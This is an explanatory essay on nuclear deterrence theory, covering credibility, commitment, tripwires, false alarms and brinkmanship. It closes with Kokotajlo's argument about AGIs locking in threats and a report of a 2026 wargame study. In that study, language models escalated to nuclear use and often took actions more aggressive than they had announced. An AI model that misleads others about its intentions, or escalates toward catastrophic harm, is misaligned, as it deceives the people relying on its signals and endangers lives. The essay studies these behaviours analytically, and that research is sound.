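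Changing one number in the example produces such a threat. If the neighbour's insurer pays part of his legal costs, suing might leave him at −4 instead of −8. Once the fence is up, giving way would leave him at −5, so he sues. The householder would get −6 from building and 0 from refraining, and so doesn't build. "Refrain, because he would sue" is now the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The neighbour doesn't need to sign anything, stake his reputation or seem unreasonable. A bigger loss from giving way would have the same effect. If suing still left him at −8 but losing the strip of garden left him at −9, he would sue. This is one reason to expect a state to fight harder for its capital than for an uninhabited rock.

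A householder who isn't sure about the insurance has to guess whether his neighbour's payoff from suing is −4 or −8. If he thinks the two are equally likely, q is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so he doesn't build. A rational challenger can therefore give way to a bluff if he can't tell it from a real threat.

The challenger's payoffs matter too. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, calls a threat capable if the challenger prefers the status quo to acting and having the threat carried out. Having the means to carry it out is not enough. The fine of 3 for a fence worth 4, for example, is not capable.

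When both players know all the payoffs in the two-move game, a threat deters only if it is both credible and capable. Zagare shows that credibility is no longer necessary if the challenger gets one more move. In his version, the challenger makes a demand, the defender concedes or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. He works through the cases in the first three rows of the table, and the last row follows by the same reasoning.

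| Would the defender rather fight than concede? | Would the challenger rather fight than back down? | Would a fight leave the challenger worse off than the status quo? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The challenger makes no demand |
| No | Yes | Yes | The defender concedes |
| Yes | Yes | No | They fight |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The challenger makes no demand |

In the first row, which is surprising, neither the householder nor his neighbour could bear a trial, but the householder can still take the fence down after the neighbour sues. The neighbour knows the householder would do so, and can therefore sue without fear of a trial. The householder would lose the fence, so he never builds it. Slantchev's weak challenger makes no challenge for the same reason.

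In this theory, deterrence therefore requires a capable threat, but capability is not enough, as the second row shows. Even a threat that is both capable and credible does not guarantee peace when the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Zagare reports that the models then always have an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but they usually have others too, and in some of those deterrence breaks down completely. He therefore regards nuclear peace as fragile, whereas Kenneth Waltz, a leading classical theorist, thought the probability of war between nuclear rivals approached zero.

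### How terrible a war should be

Classical theorists generally held that the worse a war would be, the less likely it is. Perfect deterrence theory does not support this. Suppose that war would leave the challenger at −1 and the defender at −4, and that giving way would leave the defender at −5. The defender would fight, which would leave the challenger worse off, so the challenger refrains. Then both sides buy weapons that make war 2 points worse for each. War would now leave the challenger at −3 and the defender at −6. The challenger has more to fear from war, but the defender would now rather give way, which still leaves it at −5, than fight, so the challenger acts.

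Zagare describes two thresholds for how harmful a war would be. Below the first, war would hurt the challenger too little to deter it, and above the second, making war even worse adds nothing to deterrence. When a state is protecting an ally, the more harmful war would be, the more likely deterrence is to fail. He therefore favours arsenals just large enough to deter, and opposes spreading nuclear weapons to more countries. Waltz, by contrast, recommended in 2012 that Iran acquire them.

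How much a state values the status quo also matters. The political scientist Robert Jervis complained that balance-of-power theories could not explain why the United States had not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. In perfect deterrence theory, a state that is content with a border has no reason to challenge it, however weak its neighbour is. The theory also implies that peace is more stable when only one side wants to change the status quo than when both do.

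Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush tested a version of this idea on 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. They expected settlements that one side had imposed to last longer than negotiated ones, because an imposed settlement leaves only the loser wanting to change it. The imposed settlements did last longer, even after the researchers accounted for the two sides' relative power and whether the conflict had ended decisively.

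Zagare also cites Vesna Danilovic's finding that a major power's interests in a region are a much better predictor than its bargaining tactics of whether it will deter an attack there, as one would expect if credibility comes mainly from the defender's payoffs. In 2011 Quackenbush tested the theory's predictions directly and found them "generally supported", although he had to estimate how much each government valued each outcome because nobody can observe this.

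Zagare seems generous to his own theory when he says that the record does not contradict it. The theory is not easy to contradict, because it allows for war even under the conditions most favourable to peace. He makes a similar complaint about classical theory, which he says is so loose that people can derive anything from it.

### The classical reply

Zagare reports that Waltz and McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, argued that simply possessing nuclear weapons is almost enough to deter. The threshold formula helps to explain why. If an attack would gain the challenger 4 and retaliation would leave it at −10,000, it should refrain whenever q, the probability of retaliation, is above about 0.0004, or one in 2,500. Before attacking, its leaders would have to be more than 99.96% sure that the survivors would see no point in retaliating, and it is hard to be that sure about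 people who have just lost their families.

Zagare and Kilgour are right that q is exactly zero if the payoffs in the example are known and everyone is certain to be rational, and that no penalty is then large enough to deter. But no real attacker could be that certain, so the reply seems convincing for an all-out attack on the defender's homeland. It is weaker for a small land grab or an attack on an ally, where the attacker has better reason to expect the defender to stay calm. Zagare considers those the hardest cases to deter.

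Zagare also admits an exception to his charge, Robert Powell's 1990 model of nuclear deterrence, which belongs to Schelling's tradition and still meets Selten's criterion. He accepts that the model is consistent, but he and Kilgour find other faults in it as an explanation of the long peace.

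## Binding oneself in advance

The neighbour's threat to sue fails because he can still change his mind once the fence is up. If he couldn't, the householder would be choosing between 0 for refraining and −6 for building, and would refrain. The neighbour would then get 0 instead of −5, so losing the option to back down would leave him 5 better off.

Giving up an option can help a player in a game, because the other players respond to the options he has. It can't help someone who is deciding alone, since he can always ignore an option he doesn't want. In a 1956 essay on bargaining, Schelling gave the example of a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is his limit, because every buyer makes a similar claim. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.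 Paying even $16,001 would now leave him $1,001 worse off than walking away. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept his offer.

A commitment is a step, like this bet, that removes a later choice or adds a penalty for going back on one's word. It has to come before the other side chooses. A neighbour who makes a lawsuit unavoidable after the fence is up is too late to deter the building and is now certain to get a payoff of −8. A commitment must also be hard to undo. If the buyer had made the bet with his brother, the seller would expect the brother to let him off.

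Finally, the other side has to know about the commitment. Schelling advised Stanley Kubrick on the script of *Dr. Strangelove*, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy humanity if the country is attacked. An American general orders an attack before the Soviets have announced the machine, so it deters nobody. The other side may also refuse to look. In Chicken, a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it, but this doesn't help him if the other driver is blindfolded.

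### Removing the choice or handing it over

An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat. Governments can seldom rule out doing nothing in this way, but they can give the decision to somebody who will want to respond. Suppose the neighbour gives a solicitor sole authority over the dispute, and the solicitor would earn 2 by suing and nothing by leaving the fence alone. The householder expects the solicitor to sue, and so doesn't build the fence. The neighbour's own payoffs no longer matter, provided he can't dismiss the solicitor. If he could, he would do so as soon as the fence was up.

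A country could in principle bind itself to a threat by putting a madman in charge. Some sane leaders have pretended to be mad instead. Pretending doesn't change their payoffs, so it works only if the other side is fooled. Reiter finds that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried this and failed.

A machine has no payoffs, so a fully automatic response would raise q, the challenger's estimate of the chance of retaliation, almost to 1. The Soviet Union came fairly close to building such a system in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still launch if an American strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, sensors monitored for nuclear explosions and broken communications, but officers in a bunker still had to send the launch order. Reiter likewise concludes that Perimeter did not let a computer start a nuclear war. The Soviet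 government also kept the system secret, so it can't have done much to deter American leaders.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The neighbour only needs to make yielding worse for himself by more than 3, the gap between letting the fence stand and suing. He doesn't need to make it impossible. He could sign a contract to pay a charity 4 if he ever lets a fence stand. Yielding would then leave him at −9, so he would sue. The householder therefore refrains, and the neighbour never has to pay.

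James Fearon called this "tying hands", which means setting up a loss that one suffers only by backing down. He distinguished it from "sinking costs", which means taking a loss at once, whatever happens later. A government sinks costs when it buys arms or mobilizes troops to show that it is serious. The table gives the neighbour's payoffs under each method.

| | Householder refrains | Neighbour lets the fence stand | Neighbour sues |
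|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0 | −5 | −8 |
| Hands tied by a forfeit of 4 | 0 | −9 | −8 |
| A cost of 6 sunk in advance | −6 | −11 | −14 |

The sunk cost lowers all three payoffs equally, so this neighbour would still let the fence stand. The spending can deter the householder only by showing him what kind of neighbour he has. Suppose the householder intends to build because he thinks his neighbour is probably the ordinary neighbour in the table. But the neighbour might instead be a keen gardener, who would lose 9 by letting the fence stand and 8 by suing, and would therefore sue. The gardener would pay up to 8 to prevent the fence, whereas the ordinary neighbour would pay at most 5. If the householder sees his neighbour spend 6 on surveyors and barristers, he can infer that this is the gardener, and he doesn't build.

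Someone who sinks costs therefore loses them even when the threat works, while someone who pledges a forfeit loses it only if the threat fails. Reiter quotes Fearon's conclusion that leaders "should generally prefer tying hands" where they can, even though it increases the risk of war. But if the householder builds anyway, perhaps because he never heard about the contract, the neighbour who signed it loses 8 instead of 5. Reiter argues that real leaders prefer sinking costs. When the response is a war, and especially a nuclear one, they want to keep a way out, and sinking costs leaves them one.

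The distinction is less clear in practice. A foreign base costs money up front, but a government also has to keep paying for it, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* asks how a future cost can count as sunk. It adds that policymakers rarely cite the logic of sinking costs when they take such steps. A base may also tie a government's hands if leaving would be embarrassing.

### Backing down in public

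In 1994 Fearon introduced the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers by making a threat and not following through. He argued that democratic leaders suffer more, because voters can punish them, and that this makes their threats more believable. In the example game, a president who would lose more than 3 in public standing by backing down would have to carry out the threat.

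Michael Tomz looked for these costs with survey experiments, in which people read invented crises that differ in one detail. In his scenarios, a country invades its neighbour. Respondents disapproved more of a president who promised to push the invaders out and then did nothing than of one who had stayed out from the start. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) reports that disapproval of the president who backed down was higher still if 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns similarly found that when a British prime minister failed to carry out a threat against terrorists holding British soldiers, respondents in Britain disapproved more if they read that four British pilots had been killed.

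These experiments are good evidence that audience costs exist, but they don't show that the costs are large enough to change a leader's decision. With a cost of 2, backing down would be worth −7 to the president and fighting −8, so he would still back down. A survey also can't measure how long the anger would last or how it would compare with anger over a bloody war.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They argued that leaders avoid making threats they can't back out of, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* lists their 2011 article among several that leave the evidence on costly signals mixed. Reiter and Poast also cite surveys in which presidential rhetoric significantly reduced the penalty for backing down.

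The two kinds of evidence are compatible. If audience costs were large, careful leaders would avoid incurring them, and historians would find few cases. But then leaders would seldom bind themselves this way, so audience costs would be a poor explanation of how most threats become credible.

### Alliances and stationed weapons

A treaty binds a government if abandoning an ally would damage the government's reputation. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory is more visible and expensive, so it might deter better. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared the two in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*. They identified all 23 publicly known cases of a state placing nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000, and examined whether the host countries were less likely to be attacked than other countries.

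Formal alliances with nuclear states had a significant deterrent effect, but stationing nuclear weapons in the allied country did not increase it. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, the researchers' own summary, describes the difference between host countries and others as statistically negligible. The researchers also found that alliances with nuclear states deterred far better than ordinary alliances.

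Nuclear deployments may deter attacks even though this result seems to favor tying hands over sinking costs. Governments may deploy nuclear weapons, as they may form alliances, where they think an attack is most likely, and the greater danger there could hide a deterrent effect. There were also only 23 deployments, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

It is also unclear whether the treaties worked by binding their members. Reiter argues that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough that a member could stay out of a war without breaking it. He thinks alliances deter mainly because they let armies plan together in peacetime. Joint planning seems a less complete explanation of why nuclear allies deter so much better than others, although nuclear powers also tend to have stronger conventional forces. And a treaty with loopholes can still make desertion somewhat worse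 for the deserter. In the example, making it worse by just over 3 would be enough, which is a much weaker condition than having no way out.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is a force too small to stop or seriously slow an attack, stationed where an attacker would have to fight it. Schelling's example was the garrison in West Berlin, about 12,000 Allied troops surrounded by Soviet and East German forces. He asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it very hard for the American government to stay out of the war.

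In the example game, the deaths lower both of the defender's payoffs, because the soldiers are dead whether or not their government fights. The deaths give the defender a reason to fight only if public anger or lost prestige would lower its payoff from doing nothing by more than 3 beyond that. Reiter and Poast doubt that this reliably happens. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers in the Atlantic killed 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the government eventually withdrew the rest. The only survey experiments Reiter and Poast found that asked directly about troops stationed abroad were by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, who found the tripwire effect to be small, limited to certain situations or absent.

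An attacker may also move so fast that retaliating would leave the defender worse off than giving way. Suppose a tripwire lowers the defender's payoff for doing nothing from −5 to −9, which makes fighting, at −8, the better choice. If the attacker captures the territory in two days and fortifies it, the payoff for fighting might fall to −12, and the defender would give way after all. This is a worry in the Baltic states, where NATO keeps small forces. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian troops reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

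West Berlin may not have been a case of deterrence, though it looks like the great success of the tripwire. Reiter and Poast report that, according to documents from the Soviet side, neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade. The East German and Soviet governments discussed closing the border and cutting off access to the city, but not seizing it.

Their main evidence comes from Korea, where the number of American troops fell sharply within a year. In March 1949 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many Americans were there, and Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin refused. By September, the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, a force that American officials called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion the following April, after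 Kim promised to win within days. He told Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses." The North attacked on 25 June 1950.

Reiter and Poast argue that Stalin kept worrying that the United States would intervene, as it did, but thought it would do so too late. On their reading, the small force failed because it could not slow the attack, rather than because nobody believed the American commitment.

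This argument is persuasive about Stalin's concern for speed, which is well documented. But in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China, and either event could have made him bolder. Reiter and Poast accept that the troop reduction was not enough by itself to cause the invasion.

Their third case is Belgium in 1914, where they argue that a large British force stationed in advance would have deterred Germany. General Schlieffen, who designed the German plan, wrote in 1912 that marching through Belgium would be "very difficult" if the English army was there. However, Britain had no troops in Belgium, so the case can't show how a tripwire would have performed. As a remedy, they propose a force large enough to affect the battle, which is deterrence by denial. This doesn't depend on whether soldiers' deaths would commit their government to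 fight, but it costs much more.

### False alarms

Any device that makes a response unavoidable will also make a mistaken response hard to avoid. Suppose that without an automatic system the challenger will certainly take the island, which costs the defender 5. With the system it refrains, but a false alarm would trigger a nuclear response that costs the defender 100. If the probability of a false alarm is f, the defender's expected loss is 100f. The system is worth having only if:

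100f < 5

So the chance of a false alarm must be below 5%. If the challenger had only a one-in-five chance of acting without the system, the expected loss without it would be 1, and the chance of a false alarm would have to be below 1%.

The risk also accumulates while the system stays on. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one is 4.9% over five years and 5.9% over six. If the system only ever prevents a single loss of 5, it is worth running for five years but not for six.

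The same calculation applies to less dramatic commitments. A drunken patrol might set off a tripwire, and a president who has publicly promised to answer any attack on a ship may have to act on a mistaken radar report. Leaders who don't commit themselves in advance avoid this risk.

A defender can reduce the expected loss from a false alarm by binding itself to retaliate only some of the time. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour analyse a nuclear version of Chicken in which neither side attacks if each is sufficiently likely to retaliate. In the example game, any probability of retaliation above 40% is enough, so a defender could commit itself to a lottery with a 50% chance of retaliation. A false alarm would then start a war only half the time, which cuts the expected loss from 100 to 50. The lottery is worthwhile if the chance of a false alarm is below 10%.

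A response that makes the defender lose 100 would probably hurt the challenger much more than the example assumes. If it left the challenger at −96, the threshold would be 4 / (4 + 96), or 0.04, so a 5% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter. The defender would then lose only 5 on average from a false alarm, no more than it would lose if the island were taken. Assurance would become the tighter limit, because a challenger that refrains would still risk a mistaken attack. Once the chance of a false alarm passed about 21%, the challenger would do better to take the island.

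The defender has to bind itself to the lottery as firmly as it would to certain retaliation, because otherwise it would give way even when the result was to retaliate. The philosopher David Gauthier held that deterrence did not need such precommitments. Brams and Kilgour make a related objection, that his argument makes sense only if something ensures that the threat will be carried out. No government has publicly built such a lottery. Doubt about whether a damaged chain of command could still give orders may have a similar effect, but nobody can set that probability at 5%.

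Brams and Kilgour also describe how a side that has already given way could recover by threatening to move to the worst outcome with a probability above a certain threshold. Making the threat leaves that side worse off for a while, but a rational opponent then returns to mutual restraint. In all these schemes, chance is part of a fixed response to what the opponent does, unlike in brinkmanship, where a government deliberately lets a crisis become more dangerous.

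### When both sides bind themselves

The householder can commit himself too. If he signs an unbreakable contract with a builder before the neighbour has committed himself, the fence will go up whatever the neighbour threatens. But if each binds himself without knowing that the other is doing the same, they end up with both the fence and the lawsuit, with payoffs of −6 and −8, like two drivers in Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

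Each side wants to commit before the other, since the first to commit wins. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them cowards, because they give in to credible threats, however unfair, and bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in. When two of them meet, whoever commits first can largely control the other, so both have a reason to commit early, before they know much about each other or have thought very hard.

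He was mainly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A person who vows eternal revenge may calm down, but a program might be able to rewrite its own code so that it can't give up its vow. In his example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define a fair bargain differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and neither can stop fighting.

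The definitions he mentions do give different answers. Suppose two parties must share 10 units, and the first can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 3.75 of its possible 6 and the second 6.25 of its possible 10. If the first party has bound itself to insist on 5 and the second to insist on 6.25, they cannot reach a deal, because their demands add up to 11.25.

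One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards committing before one has worked out which commitment is better. Another objection is that brutal threats are rare among people today. He answers that such threats do happen where there is no government to stop them, and that AGIs could bind themselves more easily and more credibly than people can and might care less about their reputations. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

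Some critics reply that a sensible agent would not reward a demand just because it came first. The first party above could accept a demand for 6.25 slightly less than 80% of the time. The second party's expected gain from that demand would then be slightly less than 5, so it would do no better than by asking for 5. If it demands 6.25 because it sincerely thinks that is fair, the two still reach a deal about four times in five. Like probable retaliation, this policy makes bad behaviour unprofitable without making every misunderstanding disastrous.

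The reply works well against a bully who adjusts his demands to what he expects to get, but less well against one who has already bound himself to demand 6.25 and punish refusal because he expected others to adjust to him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed an even firmer policy, which is to ignore all threats and be known to do so. Nobody who understands that a person follows this policy has reason to threaten him. But in Parfit's story, the other man on the island forgets this, threatens to blow up the island over a coconut, and carries out the threat.

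An agent might also try to stay out of the race by making its own commitment before predicting what others will do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, proposed this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. By 16 April its author had found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster, but no longer thought that ignoring the other side was an easy way to resist its influence.

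## Threats that raise a shared risk of disaster

A government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still make one more likely. It can send warships into waters where another navy is operating, or put its bombers on alert. Each step makes it easier for a nervous officer or a false radar report to set off a war that no leader would have ordered. Schelling explained how to use this danger in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where people are more likely to slip the further they go, even if they never decide to jump.

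Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. It can make a threat believable even when the defender has not bound itself in advance. Suppose the defender of the disputed island would lose 5 by giving it up and 100 in a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat to start the war. But a naval patrol with a 1% chance of leading to war carries an average loss of only 1 for the defender. If the patrol would make the challenger withdraw, the defender would rather send it than lose the island. The challenger can work this out, so the threat to send the patrol is believable.

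### How much risk each side will accept

A side's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it will run in order to prevail. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, finds it by comparing the gamble with giving way. Suppose that a state gains w by prevailing, loses s by submitting and loses d in a disaster. Running a risk r in order to prevail is then worth w(1 − r) − dr, and submitting is worth −s. The state will run the risk as long as:

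r ≤ (w + s) / (w + d)

The challenger gains 4 by prevailing, loses nothing by withdrawing and loses 96 in a disaster, so the highest risk of disaster it will accept is 4 / 100, or 4%. The defender gains nothing by prevailing, because it only keeps what it has. It loses 5 by conceding and 100 in a disaster, so its limit is 5 / 100, or 5%.

If each side knows the other's limit, there is no crisis. The challenger knows that it will have to withdraw when the risk reaches 4%, and that the defender will still be holding out then. A challenge would expose it to a 4% risk of losing 96 and gain it nothing, so it does better to leave the island alone. Powell points out that the two sides don't need to know the exact limits, as long as both know whose is higher.

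He also uses this to explain how nuclear threats can work between states that can destroy each other, since one may care more about the dispute than the other. If the defender valued the island at only 3, it would accept at most a 3% risk of disaster, and it would concede at once to the same challenger with the same weapons.

### When the limits are private

In Powell's model, the longer a crisis lasts, the greater the chance that it has gone out of control. Each state decides how long to hold out, and so chooses the highest risk it will accept. If one will accept 3% and the other 2%, the second withdraws when the risk reaches 2%, unless disaster happens first, so both run a 2% risk.

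Powell compares a contest of shared risk to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each side's bid is the risk of disaster it is willing to run. A bidder who is sure to lose should stay out, so the less resolved side never challenges when both sides know which one it is. When they are uncertain about that, both have a reason to bid.

Suppose the challenger, whose limit is 4%, thinks it is equally likely to face either of two kinds of defender. One kind gives up when the risk reaches 1%, and the other holds out to 5%. The challenger could start a crisis, wait until the risk reaches 1%, and withdraw if the defender is still holding out.

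Against the first kind of defender, this plan is worth 4 × 0.99 − 96 × 0.01, or 3. Against the second, the challenger gains nothing and runs a 1% risk of losing 96, so the plan is worth −0.96. The average is about +1, so the challenger goes ahead. If the defender turns out to be the stubborn kind, the two sides have run a 1% risk of war without either acting irrationally, and they would have avoided that risk if the challenger had known which kind it faced.

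The challenger in this example stops well short of its 4% limit because, by the time the risk reaches 1%, it has learned that the defender is stubborn and that going further would be pointless. States in Powell's model are cautious for much the same reason. Holding out longer makes the other side somewhat more likely to give way, but never certain to, and it always adds risk. In one of his calculations, a state with a limit of 10% thinks there is an even chance that its rival's limit is 10% or less. It ends up running a risk of only about 1.5%. He chose the numbers for illustration, not to estimate the risk in a real crisis.

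In the model, the risk of disaster is greatest when it is unclear which side is more resolved. The risk is low when a state thinks its rival almost certainly has little resolve. It rises as the rival's resolve seems closer to the state's own, and falls again once the rival seems clearly more resolved.

Anything that makes a disaster less harmful to a state also raises the risk it will accept. A missile shield that halved the defender's loss in a nuclear war, from 100 to 50, would raise the defender's limit from 5% to 10%. Powell was writing soon after President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002. He concluded that the system would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely unless it was extremely effective, because the government would press harder in a crisis. Leaders could know exactly how leaky the shield was and still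 find the extra risk worthwhile.

### Why the more resolved side can lose

A state with a high limit may still concede if it thinks its rival's limit is higher. Suppose the defender, whose limit is 5%, thinks there is a 90% chance that the challenger is a fanatic who will never withdraw, and a 10% chance that it will withdraw when the risk reaches 2%. If the defender plans to hold out until the risk reaches 2% and concede only if the challenger doesn't withdraw, its expected loss is about 6.4. It would lose only 5 by conceding at once, so it does. The challenger may have been the ordinary one with a limit of 4%, in which case it has won without running any risk.

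In Powell's 2003 model, too, a state gives up sooner if it thinks its rival is tough and holds out longer if its rival thinks the state is tough. A state can therefore benefit from an undeserved reputation for toughness.

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, used an earlier model in which the two sides bargain in sequence. He found that the most resolved state might not prevail, and that greater resolve could even make a state less likely to prevail. He therefore called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve, though his 2003 article uses that description. In the later model, greater resolve makes a state hold out longer if nobody's beliefs change. The 1988 result therefore seems to depend on the rules of the game and would be an unwise basis for policy.

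The 1988 article also found that reducing misperception could make a crisis less stable. In the example with two kinds of defender, a challenger that wrongly believed every defender was stubborn would leave the island alone. An accurate intelligence report that half of them give up at 1% would lead it to start a crisis.

We can learn little about armies from these models, because a state's only choice during the crisis is when to quit. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between military power and risk. In this version, a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, considers how conventional weapons affect the length of a war as well as who would win it. A longer war leaves more time for an accidental nuclear exchange. He finds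 that a defender who takes this into account may need larger conventional forces.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, while American forces prepared for a possible invasion. The blockade could not remove the missiles already there, but it brought American and Soviet forces closer to a fight that might have spread. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

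Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded from the evidence that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start it. Trachtenberg also concluded that these officials were willing to accept some risk of this and consciously used the risk to influence what the Soviets did.

This is close to what Schelling described, but Trachtenberg himself thought that brinkmanship implied leaders who were eager to outbid each other in risk. The political scientist Richard Betts likewise called it a "risk-maximizing approach". Powell replies that nobody in the model enjoys running risks. Leaders may hate every step and still take it because they would hate backing down more. He seems right, since people can bid against each other at an auction without enjoying paying.

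The way the crisis ended fits the model less well. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In Powell's model, a crisis can end only with one side backing down or with a disaster, so the model excludes a deal in which each side gives something up.

The crisis also doesn't show how large the risk was, because it ended without a war, which was the most likely result whether the chance of war was 1% or 30%. But the size of the risk matters, because a threat that leaves something to chance is empty if leaders can always keep events under control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, an exchange among scholars of international security, describes brinkmanship as resting on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. According to Powell, Schelling used the Cuban crisis to illustrate his idea but did not show systematically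 that events could escape control. Later research on nuclear accidents and military command has done much to fill that gap.

The superpowers were more careful with each other after 1962. Betts suggested that the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown both sides how far they could go. In Powell's terms, this would mean that the balance of resolve had become clearer. If so, the calm of the later Cold War is a poor guide to a dispute between new nuclear rivals, who have not yet learned each other's limits.

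### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can simulate a nuclear crisis many times to see how often it ends badly, which they can't do with a real one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

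On every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only the descriptions. The player who chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

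The rules also gave every nuclear option, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action one to three steps more aggressive. Only the player who had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

Payne measured how far each model escalated, how often its actions matched its announcements, how accurately it forecast its opponent's moves and how credible its opponents rated it. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents after choosing options that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, which could be just an announcement, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

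Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself.

| Players | Credibility of the two sides, according to Payne | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High and high | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High and high | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low and low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

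Payne describes the Claude game as reaching nuclear use on turn 4. But on turn 5 one of the players wrote that both sides had "crossed into nuclear signaling territory", which suggests that they had only made threats. That player then chose to launch several tactical strikes. In the GPT-5.2 game, the step on turn 6 was not nuclear use, because neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in any of the 40 turns.

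The Claude game shows that two players with high credibility ratings can escalate quickly, but it is poor evidence that credibility was the reason. The two GPT-5.2 players also had high ratings and never used a nuclear weapon, while the two Gemini players had low ratings and took a nuclear step on the first turn. Claude also played itself in a scenario about a rising power and a declining one, whereas GPT-5.2 played itself in one that tested whether a state would stand by its allies. It isn't clear that Claude's announcements deserved to be believed either, because across the tournament, when it chose an action that scored above 200, the action was usually more aggressive than the one it had announced.

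Deadlines may have mattered more than credibility. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of its eight games with deadlines and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. On the last turn of one of these, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Powell's formula would predict a change in this direction, because a deadline makes giving way worse for a player, and the worse giving way is, the more risk the player will accept. But each deadline came with its own scenario. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, and in another, losing would mean the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

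The game also differed from brinkmanship, which needs an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving way. Under Payne's rules, a player could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, and the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. A player who was about to lose therefore had little reason to hold back. Most of the scenarios also included warnings that weakness or delay would be disastrous. The game rewarded escalation, so it isn't surprising that the models escalated, but it is still striking that none of them offered even a symbolic concession.

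The twenty-one games show that GPT-5.2 could be restrained in one setting and not in another, which is useful to anyone who tests such models for safety. There are too few games to show how often this would happen. Each model also played itself only once, so those games can't separate the effect of credibility from that of luck. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, as Payne expected.

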